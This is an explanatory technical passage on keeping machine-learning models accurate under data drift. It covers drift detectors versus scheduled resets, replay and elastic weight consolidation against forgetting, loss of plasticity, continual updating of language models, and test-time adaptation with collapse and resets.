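On the incremental insect data, the static forest scored 19.3%, barely better than guessing among six classes, while a forest retrained on the latest batch scored 58.4%. The static forest's small training set was a handicap, but it still scored 55.8% on the abrupt version of the data, so staleness probably accounts for most of the gap.

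The adaptive and Mondrian forests had an advantage because they could learn from each label as soon as it arrived. Gower-Winter and colleagues therefore repeated the test with all four forests updating at the same intervals. The adaptive forest's accuracy fell from 88.3% to 81.1% on the electricity data and from 89.4% to 69.7% on CoverType.

On every stream, one of the two ordinary forests now had the highest accuracy of the four. An operator wouldn't have known in advance which one to choose, but the forest retrained on all data beat the adaptive forest on eight streams, and the one retrained on the latest batch beat it on seven.

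Repeated labels probably explain part of the adaptive forest's drop in accuracy on electricity and CoverType. They can't explain its drop from 87.4% to 77.0% on a keystroke dataset, where the last-label rule was right only 6.7% of the time. That stream has 1,600 examples, so waiting for a batch of 50 delays much of the learning. The matched comparison is still more realistic for an operator whose labels arrive late.

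A reset trains the model on new examples and discards old ones. The results also show the effect of discarding separately, because they compare retraining on all data with retraining on only the latest batch. Keeping the old examples gave higher accuracy on eight of the 11 streams, including a gain of 16 points on Yoga, while discarding them helped on the other three, the electricity data and both insect streams. Discarding old examples was therefore useful mainly where drift had made them misleading, and was often harmful elsewhere.

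Retraining on all past data takes more computation than retraining on the latest batch. On the 45,312 electricity examples, retraining from scratch on everything every 50 examples means building about 900 forests and processing some 20 million examples in total. Retraining on the latest batch processes each example only once. Many operators have enough computing power to retrain on everything for small tables of data, but not for a large neural network.

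### Where detectors beat blind resets

The same study also contains good evidence for detectors. The table shows the percentage accuracy of Naive Bayes under different reset rules, with the last-label rule for comparison.

| Rule | Electricity | Insects, abrupt drift | Insects, incremental drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reset | 76.3 | 53.6 | 46.5 |
| Reset every 60 examples | 86.3 | 54.2 | 39.2 |
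| Reset when DDM fires | 82.4 | 61.2 | 52.5 |
| Reset when ADWIN fires | 82.3 | 63.2 | 52.6 |
| Repeat the last label | 84.8 | 25.0 | 15.9 |

On the insect streams, labels seldom repeat, so a model that forgets too often can't compensate by copying recent answers. Sixty examples also include only about ten from each of the six classes. On the incremental stream, blind resets scored lower than no resets and about 13 points lower than both detectors. A single Hoeffding tree showed the same pattern, scoring 33.3% with blind resets, 48.1% with no resets and 52.8% with ADWIN.

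These results show that the timing of resets can matter, but the blind schedule suited this data poorly. A reset every 500 or 5,000 examples might have narrowed the gap. Blind resets of Naive Bayes beat ADWIN on eight of the other nine streams and DDM on all nine.

The choice of model usually mattered more than the reset rule. On Yoga, for example, no version of Naive Bayes or of a single Hoeffding tree exceeded 57%, while the forest retrained on all data reached 79%. An operator with a weak model should probably try a better one before tuning a detector.

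### Counting what each policy retrains on

Comparing strategies by accuracy alone favours frequent updates because it ignores how much retraining they require. Cabrera Martin, Trovati and colleagues (2026), in *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation*, therefore counted the examples each policy used for retraining. They took datasets with no time order, sorted each into five clusters of similar examples, and presented the clusters in a repeating cycle so that the inputs shifted abruptly at known times. The table shows the results for an ordinary random forest, averaged over three classification datasets.

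| Policy | Accuracy | Examples used for retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 75.4% | 0 |
| Retrain when one ADWIN detector fires | 77.0% | 1,649 |
| Retrain when any cluster's own ADWIN detector fires | 78.6% | 3,933 |
| Retrain after every batch on the latest 1,500 examples | 80.5% | 12,493 |

The first 1,649 examples raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. Using separate detectors for each cluster added another 1.6 points but required about 2,300 more examples, and retraining after every batch added a further 1.9 points with about 8,600 more.

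Separate detectors for each kind of input make sense when drift affects only one kind. If fraud rises sharply among gift-card purchases, which are 2% of payments, the overall error rate will hardly change, but a detector for gift cards could catch the rise.

However, the experiment doesn't show how much this contributed. After an alarm, the cluster policy retrained on the current batch and the one before it, while the single-detector policy used only the current batch, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data. The cluster policy was more accurate than the single-detector policy for seven of the 11 kinds of model and less accurate for the other four, although it used more examples for ten of the 11.

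Two other policies in the study used several detectors, each assigned to a different group of features. For most models, including the random forest, these policies gave exactly the same results as a single detector, probably because every detector received the model's overall errors, so dividing up the features didn't change the alarms.

Detectors save computation, as Cabrera Martin and colleagues say, but their claim that detectors also save labelling doesn't follow for ADWIN, which needs the correct label for every prediction it monitors. A policy that retrains rarely can still need as many labels as one that retrains constantly.

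### Storing old models for drift that returns

The clusters in that experiment kept coming back, but none of the four policies in the table saved old models for reuse. After each reset, the model had to relearn patterns that it or a predecessor had already learned. The same happens in fraud detection when a gang retries an old trick. A reset to the last approved version would help only if that version could already detect the trick.

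Another strategy is to store past models and reuse them when they fit the data again. The accuracy-weighted ensemble, a 2003 method that Cabrera Martin and colleagues describe, does this without an explicit drift detector.

1. Train a new model on each block of labelled data, such as a month of payments, and store it.
2. When the next labelled block arrives, test every stored model on it.
3. Give more weight to the models that do well on this block.
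4. Combine the models' predictions according to their weights.

If last year's fraud returns, a system that stores old models can give last year's model more weight without retraining it. Choosing between stored models also takes far fewer labels than training a new one. Suppose one stored model is right on 90% of the new data and another on 80%, with independent errors. About 100 labelled examples would identify the better model with roughly 98% confidence, while training a comparable model from scratch might take thousands.

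Read points out a close connection with hidden Markov models, which keep a running probability that each of several known states is the current one. When this method is applied to drift, each state is a stored relation. After every label arrives, the method multiplies each relation's probability by the probability that relation gave the label, then rescales the results to add up to 1. It also allows a small chance at every step that the current relation has switched to another.

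For example, suppose there are two relations with a 1-in-1,000 chance of switching at each step, and the older one starts with a probability of 0.1%. If each new label is three times as likely under the older relation as under the current one, six labels in a row are enough to make the older relation more probable. Without the small chance of a switch, a relation whose probability had fallen close to zero during a long absence could take a very long time to recover.

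Stored models can't help with a relation that has never occurred before, so an operator still needs a way to learn new ones. They also go partly out of date. A returning gang may use its old trick with different cards and amounts, and the stored model would then need further training, though it would be a better starting point than an untrained one. Testing every stored model on every new block takes more and more computation as the collection grows, but deleting the models that do worst on recent data risks removing those that would be useful when an old pattern returns. Late labels also delay the switch to the right model, because it can't gain weight until labels for the returning pattern arrive.

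## Updating from labelled data without losing old skills or the ability to learn

Storing a separate large neural network for every past relation takes a lot of space, so operators usually keep one network and train it further as labelled data arrives. Training on new data may erase what the network learned from old data, which is called catastrophic forgetting. After a long time, the network may also become worse at learning anything new. This is called loss of plasticity, and it can happen even if the operator prevents forgetting.

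### How new data overwrites old skills

Suppose that a tiny fraud filter gives each payment the score

a × (new account) + b × (gift card),

where each feature is 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't. The shop blocks payments that score above 0.8. At first the training data contains only one known trick, buying gift cards from new accounts, for which the right score is 1. Starting from zero, gradient descent raises both parameters equally until a = b = 0.5.

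The gang then stops, and many genuine new customers start buying ordinary goods from the shop. Their payments should score 0, but the filter initially gives them 0.5. With half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies a by 0.9. b stays the same because none of these payments involves a gift card. After five updates, a is about 0.295, so a payment using the old trick scores 0.795 and gets through. With more training, that score approaches 0.5.

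The values a = 0 and b = 1 would have handled both kinds of payment correctly. Gradient descent didn't reach them because raising b wouldn't have reduced the error on the current data. The predictions for both kinds of payment depend on a, but only the current payments influenced its value. In a large network, most parameters contribute to many different predictions, so training only on current data changes many parameters that older predictions also depend on.

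*Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) measured forgetting in a small network that learned six image tasks in a row, seeing each task's data once. Forgetting rose sharply with the amount of data per task and then levelled off, so a large batch of new labels can damage old skills more than a small one. Forgetting also increased when two similar tasks were further apart in the sequence. A fraud filter would therefore probably be worse at catching a trick that returns after a year than one that returns after a month.

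### Replaying old examples

The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples into the new training data. Suppose the shop alternates each new payment with a stored gift-card fraud. Each stored fraud adds 0.1 × (1 − a − b) to both parameters. After 50 updates of each kind, a is about 0.05 and b is about 0.93. The gift-card fraud never scores below 0.85 during these updates, so the filter keeps blocking it.

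Replay slows learning. It took 100 updates to bring a down to 0.05, compared with 22 without replay. Replay can also add far more data than the update itself contains. *InstructReplay* (2026) trained language models on new facts while replaying assistant answers to preserve their general behaviour, and used 8 to 17 times as much replayed text as new text. Each run took about two GPU-hours, excluding the time needed to generate the replayed answers.

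The operator also has to choose which examples to replay. *Towards Continuous Power Forecasting* (2026) describes two rules. Random replay draws a fixed number of examples from everything in storage, while recent replay draws only from the last few updates. Both can lose rare cases. Suppose a shop stores a million payments a month, including 200 examples of one kind of fraud from the first month, and replays 10,000 payments at each update. A random draw contains two of those examples on average after one month, but only 0.08 after two years. Recent replay drops them once they are older than the last few updates. The shop can avoid this by reserving some places in every replay sample for each serious kind of fraud.

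The timing of replay also matters, because a live model makes predictions between replay sessions. In *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* (2026), a network that replayed old examples only in periodic offline sessions got 87.6% of incoming examples right, while a system that replayed them throughout the stream got 97.7%.

More specialised methods often do no better than replay. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) compared the published continual-learning methods for spotting factory defects with ordinary methods that use simple replay, and found no consistent advantage for the specialised ones. The researchers' own method, which does no training, beat all the others tested. Because it makes no gradient updates, it also can't overwrite old skills as the toy filter did.

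### Penalising changes to important parameters

Replay is impossible if the operator has had to delete the old examples, for instance because the right to keep them has expired. An alternative is to penalise changes to the parameters that mattered most for the old data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed the best-known version, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), in 2017. It minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (β/2) × the sum over i of Fᵢ(θᵢ − φᵢ)².

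L_new is the loss on the new data, φᵢ is the value of parameter i at the end of the old training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ measures the parameter's importance, meaning how much a small change in it would alter the model's predictions on the old data. To estimate Fᵢ, the operator takes the gradient, with respect to parameter i, of the log probability that the model gives each old label, squares it and averages over the old data.

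In the toy filter, a and b affect the old trick's score equally, so both have the same importance, which we can set to 1. The loss becomes

½a² + (β/2) × [(a − 0.5)² + (b − 0.5)²].

Its minimum is at b = 0.5 and a = 0.5β/(1 + β). With β = 1, a is 0.25, so the old trick scores 0.75 and gets through, while ordinary payments still score 0.25. With β = 9, the old trick scores 0.95, but ordinary payments score 0.45, only slightly less than before the update.

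No value of β leads to the solution that handles both, because EWC penalises each parameter's movement separately, while the old trick only needs a + b to equal 1. A full matrix of importances would include the interaction between a and b, but for a network with a billion parameters it would have a billion billion entries. Even the simple version stores two extra numbers per parameter, its old value and its importance. After many updates, so many parameters may count as important that the network has little room to learn. Some methods for updating without labels use a similar penalty.

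### When forgetting is harmless and when it is dangerous

Forgetting does no harm if the old conditions will never return. If a shop stops accepting a type of card, its fraud filter no longer needs to recognise frauds with that card. Retaining that ability could even make the filter less accurate. On the insect streams in the previous section, discarding old examples raised accuracy.

Forgetting is dangerous when a condition is rare but serious. Suppose a forgotten trick returns and costs the shop €5,000 a day. With the 35-day delay from the earlier example, the shop loses €175,000 before a retrained filter can respond. Storing and replaying a few hundred examples would cost very little in comparison.

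The live error rate can't show beforehand that the model has forgotten the trick, because recent payments contain no examples of it. A representative test set hardly helps either, because if the trick accounts for one payment in 100,000, forgetting it completely lowers accuracy by only 0.001 percentage points. An operator needs a separate test set for each serious condition and should test the model on all of them after every update.

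*ContinualDrive* (2026), which tested updates to neural networks that plan a car's route through traffic, found that averages also hide larger changes. In its main run, an update to one planner changed the outcome in an average of 26–29% of the scenarios outside the group the planner was learning. The net success rate in those scenarios fell by only 0.6 to 6 points because improvements in some offset failures in others.

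The choice of baseline can also hide forgetting. A common measure, backward transfer, compares a model's final score on a task with its score just after learning that task. One planner's backward transfer in simulated driving was only −0.007, but its driving score was already 0.130 below the original planner's when the comparison began, and it finished 0.135 below. Operators should therefore compare an updated model with the one in service before the updates started.

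In some businesses, old conditions continue alongside new ones. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) studied models that help Bosch decide when to maintain its machines, using data from 25 product configurations over five years. New configurations entered production while earlier ones continued, and the machines produce too much sensor data to keep it all and retrain on it repeatedly.

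Feuerriegel combined continual-learning methods with robust optimisation, which looks for decisions that work under a range of plausible conditions. Continual learning predicted better than the baselines and reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to them. The baselines included ordinary fine-tuning on new data, domain adaptation, online learning and a separate model for each configuration.

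This is good evidence for methods that limit forgetting when old and new conditions exist side by side. A factory knows when it introduces a new configuration, so it doesn't need a drift detector to find the change. The fraud filter is a harder case because the shop gets no warning when a fraud gang starts using a new trick, and it doesn't know whether an old one will return.

### Losing the ability to learn

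Loss of plasticity reduces a network's ability to learn new tasks. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested it separately from forgetting in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) by scoring a network only on its current task. They used ImageNet, a set of labelled photos in 1,000 classes, and made each task a choice between two classes, such as cats and houses. The network trained on 1,200 images for 250 passes, was tested on 200 others and then moved on to another pair of classes. Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones, so a fall in accuracy meant the network was learning less well.

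The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear network or worse, whatever the step size. But few deployed models go through 2,000 unrelated tasks, and Dohare and colleagues say the problem may not appear at all over a small number of tasks.

Their second experiment is closer to ordinary retraining. A network learned to recognise five classes of image, then ten, and so on up to 100, while still training on all the earlier classes. At first it did better than a network retrained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it fell behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. This took only 20 updates, though each involved 200 passes through the data. The network lost plasticity even though it kept training on all the old data, which should prevent forgetting.

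Continued training can also fail without drift in the outside world. In another experiment, a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk by trial and error on a surface with constant friction. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. By 20 million steps it was failing every attempt. A learning robot's data changes even in a stable world, because the robot encounters different situations as its behaviour changes.

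Dormant units are part of the explanation. A typical unit in a neural network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. If the sum becomes negative for every input, the unit always outputs zero, and the gradient for its incoming weights is also zero. Gradient descent then can't make the unit active again unless its inputs change. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the study, found that up to 25% of units always output zero after 800 tasks on scrambled images of digits. In the robot's network, most units became dormant.

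*SingularClip* (2026) describes another mechanism, a shrinking effective step size. In networks with normalisation layers, doubling all the weights can leave the output unchanged but halve the gradients. Weights tend to grow during training, so the same nominal step size has less and less effect. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues found that before a network fails on a new task, its loss becomes nearly flat in most directions, so gradient descent has little slope to follow.

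Dohare and colleagues found that three standard techniques, the Adam optimiser, dropout (randomly switching units off during training) and normalisation, all increased the loss of plasticity. Penalising large weights reduced it in many cases.

### Resetting a few units at a time

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, reinitializes a few little-used units while the rest of the network continues to learn.

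1. After each update, calculate every unit's utility, a running average of the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights.
2. Exempt units that are younger than a set age, such as 1,000 updates.
3. From time to time, take the unit with the lowest utility among the rest. Give it new random incoming weights and set its outgoing weights to zero.

The zero outgoing weights keep the new unit from disturbing the network's predictions before the unit has learned anything. Resets are rare. In the image network's 512-unit final layer, one unit was replaced about every 200 updates. This was enough to close the gap with retraining from scratch, and the network had almost no dead units.

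The method combines continuous adaptation with very small resets and works without a drift detector. However, it doesn't protect rare skills. The running average gives most of its weight to roughly the last 100 updates, so a unit that responds only to a fraud trick nobody has tried for months will have a low utility. The algorithm may then reset the unit that the filter will need when the trick returns. Replaying examples of the trick should help too, because it keeps the unit active.

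Later work uses a different rule for choosing what to reset. In *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning*, Farias and Jozefiak (2025) reset a unit when the evidence suggests it has effectively stopped firing. Their method has one setting to tune, and they found it much less sensitive to that setting than competing methods were to theirs.

In *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks* (2025), Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues reset individual weights instead of whole units. They rank weights either by size or by size multiplied by gradient, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were removed. Resetting weights worked better than resetting units when the network was small or used layer normalisation. The two methods worked equally well in larger networks without layer normalisation.

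Layer normalisation is standard in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, so this result matters for modern systems. In tests with image transformers, however, no reset method worked particularly well until the researchers also changed how the normalisation layers represent their parameters. Resetting weights then worked best but didn't entirely solve the problem.

### Starting from old weights or from scratch

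An operator who has kept all the old data can begin each retraining from the current model's parameters (a warm start) or from random ones (a fresh start). A warm start can produce a worse model than a fresh start, even though most of the data is the same as last time.

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, split image datasets into random halves, so there was no drift between them. They trained one network on the first half until it stopped improving, then on the whole dataset (a warm start). They trained another on the whole dataset from a random start. Both fitted the training images equally well, but the warm-started network was less accurate on new images. It scored 74.4% rather than 78.0% on a dataset with ten classes, and 35.0% rather than 41.4% on one with 100 classes. On an easier dataset of house numbers, the difference was only 0.1 percentage points.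 Warm-starting barely reduced the accuracy of logistic regression, whose loss has no separate local minima.

Ash and Adams tried many step sizes and batch sizes. Some settings closed the gap, but training then took about as long as from a random start, and the final weights had little in common with the old ones. Stopping the first stage early didn't help much, because a few passes over the first half of the data were enough to do damage.

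They found that new examples produced much larger gradients than examples the network had already learned. The new data therefore dominates the updates, and the network doesn't learn from the full dataset as it would from a random start. Their remedy, shrink and perturb, replaces each parameter θ with

sθ + a small amount of random noise,

where s is between 0 and 1. In simple networks, shrinking the weights makes the model less confident without changing which class scores highest. The old examples then produce substantial gradients again, but the network doesn't have to relearn them from nothing. More shrinking generally gives better accuracy and longer training.

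Their experiments used neither a step-size schedule nor data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). Dohare and colleagues used both in their test with 100 classes and still found a gap, so these techniques don't always remove the problem. The gap appeared only after 40 classes, and the warm start had helped until then.

Similar effects have turned up in language models. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that very long pretraining can make later fine-tuning less effective, and another that shrink and perturb made pretrained models converge twice as fast during fine-tuning.

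### Updating language models on 11 years of web pages

Retraining a large language model from scratch can cost millions of dollars, so its developer may accept a slightly worse model if updating is much cheaper. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off in *TiC-LM*, using 114 monthly crawls of the web from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on the first month's crawl, then updated them on each later crawl in turn. For comparison, they retrained a model from scratch about every two years.

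The table shows how much worse the model trained under each policy predicted text than a model trained from scratch on data from all the months. Differences are in log-perplexity, so 0.082 means about 8.5% higher perplexity, and a negative number means the policy's model did better. Token counts (a token is a word or part of one) are in billions.

| Policy | Tokens | Older months | Current month |
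|---|---|---|---|
| Train on new data only | 440 | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| Train on new data with EWC | 440 | 0.055 | 0.011 |
| Replay an equal amount from every month so far | 440 | 0.001 | 0.044 |
| Half new data, half replay | 440 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Half new data, half replay, falling step size | 440 | −0.002 | 0.016 |
| Retrain from scratch about every two years | 1,160 | −0.003 | 0.037 |

Training on new data alone gave the best results on the current month and the worst on older ones. EWC removed about a third of the forgetting, while replaying old data for half of each update removed nearly all of it. Giving every month an equal share of each update worked less well because the newest month eventually made up less than 1% of the data.

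Continual updates that used half replay and lowered the peak step size from one update to the next performed as well as retraining from scratch every two years when tested on older months, and better on the current month. They used 2.6 times less computation. Retraining from scratch every month would have taken about 18.8 trillion tokens, 43 times as many as the continual run.

The saving depends on comparing one continually updated model with a whole series of retrained ones. The last model in that series trained on 220 billion tokens, half as many as the continual model. When Li and colleagues limited the continual run to 220 billion tokens as well, the same policy did worse than the retrained series on older months (0.025) and current ones (0.055). A developer who needs a new model only once would therefore do better to train it from scratch.

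Replay also helped in some subjects and hurt in others. This table uses the same unit and shows results on each subject's current material.

| Material | New data only | Half replay |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics questions and answers | 0.030 | −0.008 |
| Documentation for NumPy | 0.070 | 0.038 |
| Programming questions on Stack Overflow | 0.045 | 0.065 |
| Documentation for PyTorch | −0.002 | 0.032 |

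Mathematics changes slowly, and the early crawls contained the most useful material on it. The researchers date NumPy, a library for numerical computing, to 1995, so old web pages cover it well. PyTorch, a library for machine learning, appeared in 2016, and replaying pages from before then used training that could have gone to newer pages. A single replay share for all data is therefore a compromise, and a developer might do better to set a separate share for each subject.

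A model can forget an old crawl but still retain facts from it. Models without replay remained competitive on Wikipedia facts that hadn't changed, probably because later crawls repeated them. A fraud filter lacks this protection because payments from a gang that has stopped won't reappear in later data.

The best peak step size for the monthly updates was 30 times smaller than in the initial training. Larger values made every result worse, while smaller ones reduced forgetting but slowed learning. No continual method beat retraining on every test. On a set of 22 general tasks, the retrained model averaged 50.6%, compared with 50.1% for half replay and 49.3% for half replay when the step size also fell.

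### Fine-tuning that preserves earlier training

Developers often fine-tune a finished language model on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. To limit forgetting, they can freeze the original parameters and train an adapter, a small set of added parameters. The model can still forget, because the adapter changes its output on old inputs. *PLATE* (2026) restricts the adapter to directions of change chosen to disturb old behaviour as little as possible. Models trained this way forgot less than models trained with LoRA, the most common type of adapter, and the method needed no old data.

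How a model learned a skill also affects whether the skill survives later training. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) trained one version of a language model to reason through mathematics problems using 579 worked solutions, repeated about eight times each, and another using 4,480 solutions shown once each. Both then solved about 95% of the test problems. After one round of ordinary instruction training, the first version fell to 86.0%, while the second stayed at about 95%. With a step size three times as large, the first version fell to 59.3% after only 20 updates.

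A third version was trained on the same few problems as the first, but with a new solution each time, and it lost almost nothing. The damage therefore came from repeating the same text, not from having too few problems. Under the harsher training, the damage ranged from 13 to 61 points between runs. Replaying two of the original solutions in every batch of 32 examples prevented it in a gentler round of later training.

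Five updates on new mathematics problems, 160 examples in all, restored nearly all of the lost accuracy, so the skill had been suppressed rather than erased. If a model loses an old skill after an update, an operator could therefore try training it briefly on that skill before rebuilding it. All of these models used adapters, with the original weights frozen, so recovery may be harder after training that changes every parameter. Later fine-tuning can also make a language model less likely to refuse harmful requests as it was trained to do.

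## Updating without correct answers

Every method in the previous section learns from labelled examples. Some systems have to respond to drift before labels arrive, and others never get any. For example, a model that recognises road signs from a car's camera may have to work in thick fog that was rare in its training images, and nobody labels the signs as the car drives past. Test-time adaptation updates the model using only the new inputs and the model's own predictions.

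### Making predictions more confident

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced the method that many later ones build on. Tent adjusts an image classifier so that its predictions on each batch of images become more confident. It measures uncertainty by entropy,

H = −(the sum over classes c of p_c × log p_c),

where p_c is the probability the model gives to class c. Entropy is zero if one class gets all the probability and highest if every class gets the same share.

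Tent changes only the network's normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through it. Each of these layers handles many channels, and each channel responds to a different kind of pattern.

1. For each channel, take the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the values in the current batch, and replace each value x with (x − μ)/σ.
2. Multiply the result by a scale γ and add a shift β. The network learned both during training.
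3. Make the predictions and use them.
4. Work out the average entropy of the predictions, and move every γ and β slightly in the direction that lowers it. The change takes effect from the next batch.

The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the parameters, and the rest stay frozen. Step 1 helps even without learning. For example, fog lowers an image's contrast, which squeezes a channel's values together. Dividing those values by their own standard deviation spreads them out again.

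Step 4 relies on the fact that confident predictions are more often right. On ImageNet-C, a set of photos with 15 kinds of artificial corruption such as noise, blur and fog, step 1 alone gave an error of 49.9%, and the full method cut this to 44.0%. But Tent increased the error of a model that was already mostly wrong. A network trained on handwritten digits misread 71.3% of the digits in photos of house numbers, and Tent raised this to 79.8%.

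### How a mistake reinforces itself

Suppose there are two classes and the model gives an input the score z, which it converts to a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) for the first class. A score of 0.4 gives 60%. The slope of the entropy is −z × p(1 − p), so gradient descent with step size λ changes the score to

z + λ × z × p(1 − p).

With λ = 1, the score rises from 0.4 to about 0.5 and the probability from 60% to 62%. After ten such updates, the probability is 90%. From the same starting score, an update from a label would raise the score by 0.4 if the first class was correct and lower it by 0.6 if it wasn't, while the entropy update raises it by 0.1 in both cases.

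In a real network, predictions depend on the same parameters, so an update based on one prediction can reverse another. Suppose a fraud filter gives positive scores to payments it considers genuine and negative scores to suspected fraud. A batch contains a genuine payment with a score of 1 and a fraudulent one with a score of −0.4, so both predictions are right. The only adjustable parameter is a shift β, which is added to both scores. The genuine payment would raise β by 0.20 and the fraudulent one would lower it by 0.10, so the averaged update raises β by 0.05.

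If similar batches keep arriving, the fraud's score passes zero after six updates. From then on both payments raise β, and after 20 updates the filter gives the fraud a 91% probability of being genuine. The average entropy has fallen at every step, so by Tent's measure the filter has steadily improved.

A model can always reduce the entropy of a single prediction to zero by giving all the probability to its top class. Wang and colleagues update shared parameters on whole batches to prevent this, but as the example shows, changing a shared parameter can also push a whole batch into one class. This failure is called collapse, and it means the model assigns nearly all inputs to a few classes.

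Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, reproduced collapse in a simple simulation. Their classifier represented two classes by bell curves centred on 0 and 2. It assigned each new example to a class, then moved that class's curve slightly towards the examples assigned to it. The classifier stayed accurate when left alone. But after they switched 10% of the examples it had correctly assigned to the second class over to the first, the first class's curve gradually moved towards the second, took in more and more of the second class's examples and ended up covering all the data.

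In a test with ten image classes, similar classes merged first. The collapsed network classified almost every animal as a deer and vehicles in general as airplanes.

In *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) ran Tent through 15 corruptions in a row without resetting its weights. Its error rose from 37.2% on the first corruption to 90.4% on the last. The unadapted network got only 41.2% of the images with the last corruption wrong, so that corruption wasn't especially hard.

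Early results can be misleading. Hoang and colleagues tested several methods on the same sequence of corrupted ImageNet photos 20 times. RoTTA's error fell from 68.3% on the first pass to 61.8% on the third, then climbed to 99.6%. TRIBE had the lowest error over 20 passes on a set of smaller images, but deteriorated when they extended the test to 40.

### A longer test and a scheduled reset

*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), a benchmark long enough to expose late failures. Each stream has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the usual test. Every image has two corruptions, such as motion blur and snow. Over the stream, one fades in small steps while the other grows, and then a third starts to replace the second.

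To keep the difficulty constant, they measured an unadapted network's accuracy on 463 million corrupted images, covering every combination of corruptions and severities. They then chose combinations that kept its accuracy near 34% (easy), 17% (medium) or 2% (hard). The benchmark has 27 streams, one for each combination of three difficulty levels, three speeds and three orders.

RDumb returns the model to its original weights every 1,000 batches of 64 images. Between resets it runs ETA, a more selective version of Tent that doesn't update the model on predictions that are too uncertain or too similar to its average past prediction. On corruptions set aside for tuning, ETA reached its best accuracy after about 200 batches and then declined more slowly than it had risen. Resetting every 125 batches therefore cut learning short, and accuracy was 42.1%, compared with 46.7% when resetting every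 1,000 batches and 46.4% every 2,000.

The table shows accuracy in per cent for a standard convolutional network, averaged over the nine streams at each level.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New normalisation statistics only (step 1) | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
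| EATA | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Press and colleagues count a method as collapsed when its accuracy falls below the unadapted model's, a looser definition than the loss of classes described above. Six of the eight earlier methods they tested collapsed by this definition on the medium and hard streams: Tent, CoTTA, ETA and three others based on self-generated labels or similar objectives. ETA had looked stable on the shorter test, where its accuracy was 43.8%.

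EATA adds to ETA a penalty similar to elastic weight consolidation's. It kept working on this network but not on a vision transformer, where it scored 38.5% on the medium streams, compared with 42.0% without adaptation and 50.2% for RDumb. Recomputing the normalisation statistics beat the unadapted network at every level. This method learns nothing from one batch to the next, so it can't accumulate errors, which makes it a sensible baseline for more ambitious methods.

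RDumb wasn't the best choice for every network. On the hard streams, EATA beat it on four of nine networks, and one transformer scored 8.0% with RDumb but 9.3% with no adaptation.

A small model helps explain why accuracy can rise before it collapses. Press and colleagues applied Tent to two classes separated along one direction, with noise mostly at right angles to it. With moderate noise, Tent found an accurate solution and stayed there. With more noise, it reached the accurate solution but then moved past it, because relying on the noisy direction made its predictions even more confident. The weights kept growing, but in a full-sized network they grew explosively only after accuracy had collapsed, so an alarm based on their size would have gone off too late.

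### Resetting when predictions become concentrated

RDumb resets the model whether or not it is failing, and each reset discards everything the model has learned since the last one. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) proposes adaptive and selective reset to address both problems.

1. For each batch, average the model's raw class scores over all the images and convert the averages to probabilities. The concentration score C is the negative entropy of these probabilities. With 1,000 classes, C is −6.9 if the probabilities are even and 0 if one class has everything.
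2. Keep a moving average of C. It starts at a deliberately high value, −6.2 for 1,000 classes, which prevents a reset in the first few batches.
3. If C exceeds its moving average, reset immediately and put the average back to its starting value.
4. Choose how much to reset. The share of layers returned to their original weights is 0.5 + 20 × (C − its average), up to a maximum of 1, counting from the output end. An excess of 0.01 resets the last 70% of the layers.
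5. Pull important parameters back towards stored averages of their past values, using a penalty like elastic weight consolidation's.

Resets begin with the layers nearest the output because wrong labels tend to corrupt them first. The averages in step 5 give equal weight to every batch since the last reset, because the most recent parameters are the most likely to be corrupted when a reset is due. Another rule compares the top predictions of the adapted and original models. The more often the predictions differ, the stronger the pull in step 5 and the more slowly the moving average changes.

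Lim and colleagues added scheduled and adaptive resets to ETA and to ROID, a method that continually mixes some of the original weights back into the adapted ones. They reran the older methods, so their figures differ from those of Press and colleagues, slightly for most methods and a lot for ETA on the medium streams. The table shows percentage accuracy on CCC.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
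|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.89 | 16.87 | 1.27 |
| ETA | 43.24 | 19.03 | 0.32 |
| ETA, reset every 1,000 batches | 49.47 | 39.42 | 9.77 |
| ETA, adaptive resets | 51.20 | 41.88 | 17.10 |
| ROID | 49.88 | 40.47 | 12.48 |
| ROID, reset every 1,000 batches | 49.69 | 40.05 | 15.41 |
| ROID, adaptive resets | 51.41 | 42.80 | 22.21 |

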